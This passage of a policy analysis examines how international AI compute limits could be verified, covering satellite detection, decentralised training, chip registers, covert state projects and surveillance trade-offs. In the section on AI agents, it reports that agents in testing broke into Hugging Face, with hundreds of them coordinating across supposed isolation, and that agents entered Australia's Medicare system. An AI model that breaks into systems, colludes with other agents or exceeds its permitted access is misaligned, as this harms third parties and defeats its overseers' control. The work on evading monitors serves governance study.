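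The 10,000 figure comes from Joshua Clymer's satellite program alone, so it does not rule out detecting smaller sites by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten do not count unpublished methods that intelligence agencies may have. Their analysis also gives no size limits for intercepted communications or ground sensors, and it covers only AI accelerators, not the graphics cards in ordinary computers.

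### The limits that agreements would enforce

How much these blind spots matter depends on the threshold an agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give numerical thresholds, and all four date from 2025. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Some of these thresholds apply to the total number of operations used to train a model, and others to a cluster's speed in operations per second.

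| Proposal | Training total that triggers oversight | Training total that is banned | Cluster speed that triggers oversight | Cluster speed that is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) |

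The conversions to H100s use the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, half as many chips would reach each limit.

Satellites could help enforce both bans on cluster speed, which begin at roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, but would be of little use for the oversight rules, which begin at 1,000 H100s or fewer. Governments have so far set much higher thresholds than that. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, more than 6,000 times the limit of 16 H100s.

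A cluster of 16 H100s is weak on its own. At a third of its peak 8-bit speed, it would reach 10²² operations in 11 days but need three years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The low limit makes more sense as a precaution against many small clusters working together, or against progress that makes a small cluster more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement would have to lower its thresholds over time.

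They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known facilities within the rules, keeping new chips within the control system, and finding hidden facilities. They argue that the search for hidden facilities fails first as thresholds fall, because the other two tasks concern chips the authorities already know about. If states could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

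### Why distance slows training

Small clusters threaten a limit on training only if they can work together, and the links between them make that difficult. When several machines train one model, each usually holds a full copy and works on different text. After each round, they combine the changes they have calculated to keep the copies identical. This is quick inside a cluster, because an H100 server has 400 gigabits a second of network capacity per chip. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits a second, less than a six-thousandth as much.

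Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It was trained on 14.8 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million per round | About 235,000 |
| Data that each machine exchanges per round | 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits | 43 trillion bits |
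| Time per round | 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits a second | About 8 days |
| Time for the whole run | 235,000 × 8 days | About 5,000 years |

Researchers have found several ways to reduce this traffic. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that cuts it by a factor of up to 500 by letting each site train alone for up to 500 rounds before exchanging results with the others. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the model learns less from the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, dividing a run among eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase in the number of sites lost another third, 1,000 sites with 100 H100-equivalents each would train about as well as a single cluster of 26,000. That is a long extrapolation from small experiments, but it suggests that an owner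 who split a run this widely would lose most of the computing capacity.

The sites can also send smaller messages by rounding each number to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Both approaches lose some information.

A third approach divides the model across machines, so that each holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Small machines can then help train a model that none of them could hold alone. But they have to communicate constantly, so the intermediate results also need heavy compression. Pluralis, a company developing this approach, reports in *Agora* (2026) that it can cut the volume of data about a hundredfold.

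A company with several large data centres can train a model across them much more easily, because it can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites next to gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would use more than 400 MW each on average, and every one would be easy to see from orbit.

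### A thousand times behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

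A larger run followed in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time trained a model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable equipment could join, and at least 70 did at some point. In each round, participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. Compression cut each update from about 288 gigabytes to about 2.

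| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at once, with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
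| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 older A100 chips |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's own cluster |

The totals for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B come from the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token.

Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, still used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The real gap may be wider, because developers of newer models rarely publish enough information to estimate their compute.

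Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, compares Covenant-72B to a model from 2023 or 2024.

A high parameter count can make a training run sound more advanced than it is. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents his company's model as the largest that anyone has trained in this way. But the company stopped the run after about two days to save money, when it had processed only 1.1 billion tokens. At the reported 9,000 tokens a second, a trillion tokens would have taken about three and a half years. The chips were in five data centres, so the run shows that distant machines can work together on a very large model, but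 not that anyone can finish training one outside data centres. *Pluralis-8B* is better evidence of that, since its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards and kept going for 40 days. Such cards are outside the scope of Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, and a register of AI accelerators would not list them.

From June to August 2026, participants in the network that had produced Covenant-72B competed to improve a smaller model, with 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. Each took the current best version, trained it separately and submitted the result.

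These runs are also unusually public. Participants in Covenant-72B left entries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so anyone could look up which accounts took part. They also exchanged their updates through one company's storage service. A group that wanted secrecy would have to give up open recruitment, which is how these projects get their machines.

Epoch AI thinks that slow connections will not hold decentralised training back for long, but that developers using it are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It uses two earlier networks as a guide to the possible scale. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

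Whether a thousandfold gap is reassuring depends on where the compute limit is set. Training Covenant-72B took about half the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but only a two-thousandth of the highest proposed limit. A network the size of Folding@home could exceed the 10²⁵ limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in less than two months.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats an argument by a scholar named Mueller as the strongest sceptical position on controlling compute. Mueller regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could govern only by taking total control of computing infrastructure. The study also warns that the largest training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Mueller's argument is strong against a limit of 16 H100s that officials try to enforce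 by looking for buildings, but much weaker against a limit near the frontier, where a developer still needs tens of thousands of chips that only a few factories can make.

### Countermeasures for scattered training

Distributed training could let developers train models above existing and proposed compute thresholds without a large, detectable cluster, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rahman based this conclusion on a simulator fitted to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the results for hundreds or thousands of sites are extrapolations. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain.

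The study then rates six countermeasures. The ratings are Rahman's judgements, since nobody has tried most of these measures against AI training.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| A threshold for memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
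| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The case for a chip register depends on distributed training being inefficient. If scattered machines need more chips to train an equally good model, their owner has more purchases to explain. The register's weakness is the chips already in use, most of which cannot report their location.

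Whistleblowers become more important as sites multiply, because every site needs someone to install and repair its hardware. Meta recorded one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training its Llama 3.1 model. At that rate, 100,000 chips spread across a thousand sites would have 48 failures a day. Each repair technician might know of only a few sites, but any of them could report what they knew.

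The American financial regulator, the SEC, already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards to people who report chip smuggling. Rahman proposes another programme to reward people who report unauthorised training. This programme would have much less effect on a foreign government's project, whose staff would find it hard and dangerous to contact an American agency.

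Existing proposals define a cluster only by its speed, which leaves a gap that a memory threshold would close. Rahman would also count any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force a developer to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Each extra site would bring more purchases, more staff and another chance of discovery, though scattered training would still be possible.

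Inspectors and financial investigators would follow up the leads. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors of scattered computing would need to visit several suspected sites at once, because some newer training methods continue when a few machines drop out. Investigators could also trace payments, since even a scattered project near the frontier would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

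Network flow records have limited value, given the low rating for traffic monitoring. Eight sites exchanging hundreds of gigabytes every hour produce a clear pattern, but compression like Covenant-72B's removes most of that volume. An operator may also try to disguise what remains. Flow records are therefore more useful for tracing a suspected site's partners than for finding the first site.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

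China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a rough test of whether a powerful state can find scattered machines. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and within weeks several provinces had ordered mines to close. Unlike a foreign observer, the authorities controlled the police, the power grid and the internet providers.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates how much mining takes place in each country. Most miners join a *pool*, which combines its members' computing power and shares out the proceeds. The pool's servers record the internet addresses members connect from, and several pools gave the centre totals by location. The centre estimated China's share of the world's mining at about 46% in April 2021, zero in July and August, and 22% in September. In January 2022 the estimate was 21%, second to the United States.

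The September estimate implies the machines used about 1.5 GW of electricity, 15 times as much as the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that equipment of that period used 50 watts per trillion guesses a second.

Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had at first hidden their location behind foreign relay services. They listed small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways miners kept operating.

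The estimates have serious weaknesses. They covered pools with less than half of the world's mining, and the researchers had to assume that the other pools' members were in the same places. Internet addresses can also give the wrong location. Cambridge's figures showed substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, but the researchers knew of no large mines there and suspected that relays had inflated the totals. The two months at zero were almost certainly wrong for the same reason. The published map stops in January 2022. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that China had about 14% of the world's mining, but that figure has similar problems.

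Even if the estimates are roughly right, they don't show that the authorities failed to find the machines. Some local officials may have known about mines and left them alone, for instance because the mines used surplus electricity. The ban also drove many of the biggest operators abroad, mainly to the United States and Kazakhstan. That fits the size-by-size analysis, in which large sites are the easiest to find.

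Cryptocurrency mining is also much easier to scatter than AI training. Each mining machine works alone and exchanges only tiny messages with its pool, so a thousand small mines produce as much as one large mine with the same machines, whereas a thousand small AI clusters would lose much of their capacity to poor communication. China's experience therefore suggests that rules covering every small machine are hard to enforce, but it is weaker evidence about whether training near the frontier could be hidden.

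### AI agents on other people's machines

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, send messages or take other actions without a person approving each one. If an agent used other people's machines without permission, there might be no suspicious building to find, because the machines would already have owners, electricity accounts and legitimate uses. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 72 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on one or two H100 chips. The operation would resemble a botnet more than a hidden data centre, so investigators would have to look for unusual activity on computers.

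Companies and their victims hold most of that evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

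METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR could establish this much because OpenAI cooperated.

In the other case, AI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The Australian government did not receive a report until September, and until then it could not use the report to look for damage or warn anyone affected.

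Hugging Face disclosed its own intrusion within days, but the public learned which agents were responsible because their developer looked for the cause and reported it. Governments can require such reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to report only certain kinds of serious incident, within 15 days of discovering them, which does not help if the developer fails to notice anything. A reporting duty would also be of little use if an agent ran on a stolen copy of a model, because the developer would have no logs of what it did. The owners of the machines would then have to detect the agent themselves.

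## Whether a large facility could stay hidden

Scattered machines are hard to find, but a project near the frontier of AI still needs tens of thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, and the easiest way to arrange them is in one place. The argument that a government could not keep such a place secret runs as follows:

1. A large facility needs many chips, a lot of power and many people.
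2. Each of these leaves traces.
3. Several independent methods look for the traces.
4. At least one method will therefore find the facility.

"Large" here means 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 to 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility at the top of this range would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think anyone could rule out a hidden facility at either end of the range if its owner were trying to conceal it. They say they have not studied concealment in depth.

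### What the owner already has

The first premise is the least likely to be wrong. At 2025 server prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, use as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, and would need technicians to make repairs every day.

But the owner may have bought the chips years ago. A tracking system records only purchases after it begins, and a government that expects an agreement can set chips aside beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter an agreement through their owners' declarations. Monitors would therefore start with a list whose accuracy depends on the owners' honesty. An owner who left 50,000 chips off that list would need to buy only spare parts afterwards.

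### Traces that a government controls

A government can suppress some traces of a large facility much more easily than others. It can order its utility to keep an account secret, forbid newspapers to report on the site, and imprison people who talk about it, but it can't stop a foreign satellite from passing overhead or alter a foreign chip maker's sales records.

Foreign governments may see a facility without being able to tell what it is. Around 2001, Syria began building a nuclear reactor with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. American officials said in 2008 that their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images in 2005 but could not work out its purpose. Photographs taken inside it, which Israel reportedly obtained, showed in 2007 that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, before it had started operating. The building was visible from orbit,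 so the second premise held, but identifying it took roughly six years and a human source.

### Methods that fail together

The third premise matters most because combining independent methods quickly raises the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four methods each have a 50% chance of finding a facility within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If all four succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50%.

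Detection methods are only partly independent of one another. Satellites, drones and thermal cameras are all used mainly to look for cooling equipment, so a building whose cooling looks ordinary may escape all three. A power company's records come from a different source, but they measure the same energy that the cooling equipment removes as heat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "largely independent" layers of verification and treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Three of the layers rely on security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. Inspectors cannot attach a device to a machine they have not found, so these layers are most useful at known sites. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They can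 lead to an unknown site, but a small and loyal staff makes whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies all less productive. A search is therefore more likely to succeed if it combines evidence about the building with evidence about the chips' history and the people involved.

### A million buildings

In an example with invented numbers, a country has a million buildings, and 100 of them contain hidden computing sites. A test that catches 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would find 95 real sites and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A second test can remove most of the false alarms from such a wide search, but only if it is independent of the first.

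The agency then applies a second test with the same error rates and keeps only the buildings that both tests flag. The result depends on whether the two tests' errors are independent. In the last row of the table, the second test wrongly flags 30% of the ordinary buildings that the first wrongly flagged. Both might flag a cold store, for example, if they looked for cooling equipment. The tests also tend to miss the same hidden sites.

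| Tests | Hidden sites flagged | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two related tests | 94 | 3,000 | 3% |

Two independent tests leave about 190 buildings to visit. Visiting them all would take more than ten years at 18 inspections a year, the limit under New START. Visiting the 3,094 buildings flagged by both related tests would take about 170 years. An agreement would need far more inspections or another source of evidence.

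To miss as few sites as possible, the agency could instead check every building that either test flags. If the tests are independent, the expected number of hidden sites that escape both is 0.25, so the agency would probably miss none. If the related tests share four of their five misses, four sites escape. The agency also has to check nearly 20,000 false alarms if the tests are independent and about 17,000 if they are related.

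Treaty monitors may worry more about a single hidden site than about a hundred of them. If only one exists, two independent tests still produce 100 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of flags are correct.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence that no facility exists, but its strength depends on how likely the methods were to find one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden facility. If the methods would find it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the methods share a weakness and would find it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 11%.

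### The limit set by untraced chips

Tracing who owns the world's AI chips limits how large a hidden cluster could be, whatever its building looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, even after further research, on the order of a million chips would have no known owner, so a hidden cluster built from untraced chips could contain no more than that.

This limit is high, since a million H100s would match the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, and would draw about a gigawatt. The highest threshold for a ban in any of the proposals is 10²⁷ operations. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would reach it in about five weeks using 16-bit arithmetic, or two and a half weeks using the faster 8-bit arithmetic. The untraced chips could also fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

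A real hidden cluster would probably be much smaller than this limit, because the untraced chips belong to many owners in many countries and some are less powerful than an H100. But the limit could also be too low, because a government could requisition chips from a company whose purchases are public. Nobody would notice without counting the chips at that company's sites. For China alone, the most relevant number may be the 1.12 million chips that researchers have attributed to the country without naming the owners.

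### Why proposals follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can spread one training run across many buildings. Chips are also more closely tied to what an agreement would regulate, because AI accelerators, unlike warehouses, have few uses outside AI and related computing.

In the simplest form of verification, inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately if states granted access. Checking what the chips are doing would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware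 in each data centre and a separate data centre, trusted by all sides, to run checks without exposing anyone's secrets.

A state might try to avoid tracking by making its own chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. If better algorithms made simpler chips dangerous, a smaller factory might be enough, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied. Theft during transport is harder to dismiss, because better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a thief needs.

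Koopmanschap and Barten warn that unless monitors can find the chips that disappeared before tracking began, monitors will see only the compute that owners choose to show. They still advise against concentrating research on detection, because it may be easier to make progress on tracking and on monitoring known sites.

### Inspectors and informants

When remote methods leave a suspicion unresolved, an inspection can settle it. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies voluntarily give nuclear inspectors tips about possible undeclared sites, and the inspectors combine these with their own limited information before investigating. Such inspections are much more common in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes them politically easier. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to check buildings that look suspicious in satellite images or power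 records.

The nuclear record is encouraging but short. The strongest systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were only a few, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but there was time for other states to discover the weapons programmes, or for their owners to abandon them, before they produced a weapon. A hidden cluster would leave less time, because it could finish a large training run in months.

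Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training. To monitor test bans, an international network of 300 stations detects the sound waves from an explosion and samples the air for the particles it releases. Training an AI model gives off no comparable signal that crosses borders.

A state that is hiding something may refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and that other states could take it as a sign of something worse, as they do with nuclear inspections. But a state might also refuse because the building holds unrelated military secrets, so an agreement would need a way to inspect the chips without exposing those secrets.

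Whistleblowers can help before there is a building to inspect. As an invented example, suppose 500 people know enough to report a hidden facility, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. If only 50 people know, the chance is about 5% a year. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, because a government that punishes one informant frightens the rest.

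*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The success of interviews depends on how well the accomplices can lie. But both methods are simple enough to start soon, and an insider can reveal a building's purpose, which the satellite images of Al Kibar could not.

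### The silos in western China

In June and July 2021, private analysts reported finding two large fields of nuclear missile silos under construction in western China. The Federation of American Scientists found the second field, with more than 100 suspected silos, in images from Planet Labs. China had announced neither field, and its control over its own press did not prevent foreign satellites from photographing them.

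The US military may have known already. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, came close to confirming this on Twitter. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, two political scientists writing for Good Authority, think the command had probably known about the silos for a long time, because the government has far better sensors than think tanks do. They suggest it stayed silent because an announcement might have revealed how the United States collects intelligence and might have created public pressure for a harder line against China. They infer this from what the government can do, not from documents.

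Governments have kept discoveries of hidden facilities quiet before. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a secret Iranian uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which American officials said they had been watching for years. Nobody has announced a hidden data centre, but that is weak evidence that nobody has found one. A discovery kept secret is of limited use to an agreement, because the other members cannot act on it.

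The silos are a favourable case for the argument that large projects cannot stay hidden. They stood in open desert in a regular grid, and analysts already knew what Chinese silo construction looked like. A single data centre in an industrial district would be much harder to recognise. China may also have wanted foreigners to see the silos. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg cite the nuclear weapons expert James Acton, who described a possible "shell game" in which China builds more silos than it has missiles, so that an attacker cannot tell which ones are loaded. If so, the discovery is weak evidence of how well China can hide something it wants to keep secret.

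### Estimates of a covert AI project

The most detailed estimates of how much compute a state could hide accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Its estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and America's countermeasures are competent. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, quotes the result that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the largest known data centre had in late 2026.

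These figures measure how much compute could go missing. They do not give the chance that someone would later find the project, because the median does not yet account for detection, according to a reply in the same discussion. The wording also sets a high bar, since the United States might have strong suspicions long before it had unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project describes its uncertainty as substantial and says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

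Scott Alexander gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's range. He says the group calculates that a project with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. His account is not an independent check because he wrote some of the scenario's text, though he presents the opinions in his post as his own.

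The long delay depends on a further estimate by the AI Futures Project, which expects that a tenfold cut in compute would make an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio held for another tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, with an interval of about 12 to 64. The hidden project's progress is therefore very uncertain, even under the group's own assumptions.

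Leaked research could also shorten the delay. A hidden project can learn new algorithms from the outside world but cannot copy chips. The plan therefore lets monitored compute grow, which shrinks the hidden share, but tightly limits algorithmic progress. One reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed not to develop. The researcher Tom Davidson raised a different problem, which he called "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, all the additional monitored compute could quickly be used for dangerous research.

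### Whether rivals can see enough to threaten sabotage

Some strategists think rivals can already see enough of each other's AI projects to hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A threatened state would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and threats against other assets.

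The threat works only if a state can find its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think it can. They say that an American superintelligence project in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite". They think that moving the largest data centres deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and saboteurs could still get in during construction. They also think that a single zero-day in Slack, an office messaging program, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

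The claim about location is convincing for the very largest projects. Anyone can buy images of a site the size of Colossus 2, and a state that fears only such projects doesn't need to find every cluster of 10,000 chips, though a treaty's monitors might have to. The evidence is weaker for smaller sites. Hendrycks and colleagues write that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a smaller one. Their point about zero-days may be right for companies with ordinary office software, but a secret government project could have much stricter security.

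A government could know where a data centre is without knowing that dangerous work is taking place there. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible project in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work around the clock to design better AI. From outside, the machines running those copies could look much like machines that answer customers' questions.

A mistake would also do more harm than under a treaty, where a false alarm leads to an inspection. In the invented example with two independent tests, more than half of the flagged buildings were false alarms, so a state that attacked all of them would start a conflict by hitting hospitals and cold stores. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone". They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report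 only whether it complied. Their theory therefore depends on some of the cooperation that a treaty would provide, as well as on espionage.

Deterrence can fail even when detection is likely. If a state has an 80% chance of losing a secret project to sabotage, the project is still worth attempting when success is worth more than four times what the state would lose by being caught. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value success that highly. To deter a project, a rival also has to reveal that it can see it, rather than watch in silence as Strategic Command may have watched the silos. Revealing this risks exposing the source or sensor that found the project.

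Some dangerous research may need so few chips that it doesn't require a large facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on the research itself, including a group for finding covert projects. It includes loss of privacy among the drawbacks, because these checks involve monitoring researchers.

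## Whether monitoring machines can be kept from becoming monitoring of people

An authority that enforces a compute threshold wants to know about chips and buildings, but many of its methods also collect information about people. Supporters of monitoring can argue that this is avoidable because the authority needs facts only about facilities, it can collect those facts separately, and courts, inspectors and legislatures can stop officials who try to go further. Each of these claims holds only in some circumstances.

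### How small a site the authority has to find

An authority can usually find and measure a 100 MW site without personal information. Finding out who uses it and what it runs is more intrusive. A cloud provider has to check its customers' identities, and an investigator who reads job records may come across customers' files or chatbot conversations.

As the threshold falls, the authority has to look at more places, and more of them are offices and homes.

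| Compute at one site | What the authority would search | What else it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | Permits, satellite images and a few very large electricity accounts | Little about individuals |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Accounts of hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores | How busy each business is, and when |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Accounts of small businesses, or a register of chip owners | Staff working hours, or owners' names and addresses |
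| One eight-chip server | Household meter readings or thermal images of homes | When people sleep, eat and go out |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a garage. American courts treat thermal scans of homes and frequent meter readings as searches, so a register of chips would be easier to defend than either. An eight-chip server costs about $250,000, so nearly every owner on the register would be a company. If better algorithms forced the limit down to the level of consumer graphics cards, the register would list millions of people who play video games.

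### When the records arrive mixed

Whether an authority can avoid collecting personal data depends largely on who sorts the records. A utility can search its own accounts for steady loads above 1 MW and hand over only the matching addresses, so the authority never sees a household's readings. A chip maker can do the same with its sales records. When an authority intercepts or buys data, it receives all the records and searches them for the machines itself.

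Network flow records that could reveal eight sites training a model together can also reveal which websites a person visits. In a court filing, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT list five military bodies that have bought access to such records. One is the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which has also bought the locations of phones in the United States. Its analysts need only internal approval to search that location data.

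To find the builders of a secret data centre through their phones, an analyst would need to know the movements of every phone in the region. Removing names from the data does little to protect the phones' owners. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four records of where a phone was and when were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million users they studied.

An agency can also reuse records collected for ordinary purposes. ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, has used utility records, driving licences and number plates to profile millions of US residents, according to the ACLU and CDT. An agency searching for data centres learns little about any individual from a list of electricity customers, but immigration officers can use the same list to find someone's home. Careful collection is therefore not enough unless the law also limits later use.

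### What AI changes

Intelligence agencies have long been able to collect more data than their staff could read, which gave people some protection in practice. An expert quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) says the remaining limit is analysis, not collection. AI is now reducing that limit. The ACLU and CDT argue that a model can analyze in moments a dataset that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months.

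Suppose an agency holds a 2,000-word file on each of 330 million people. At eight minutes a file, 22,000 analysts would need a year to read them all. An AI model would process about 900 billion tokens to read the same files, which would cost roughly $900,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

A model can also combine records that reveal little on their own, for example by matching an unnamed phone to the person who sleeps at one address and works at another. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist, told Bang and Gallagher of Bloomberg that language models can infer personality traits and likely political views (*Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*). Such inferences are often wrong. If the model in the example misjudged one person in a hundred, 3.3 million people would have false entries in their files, and no analyst would have time to check those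 entries.

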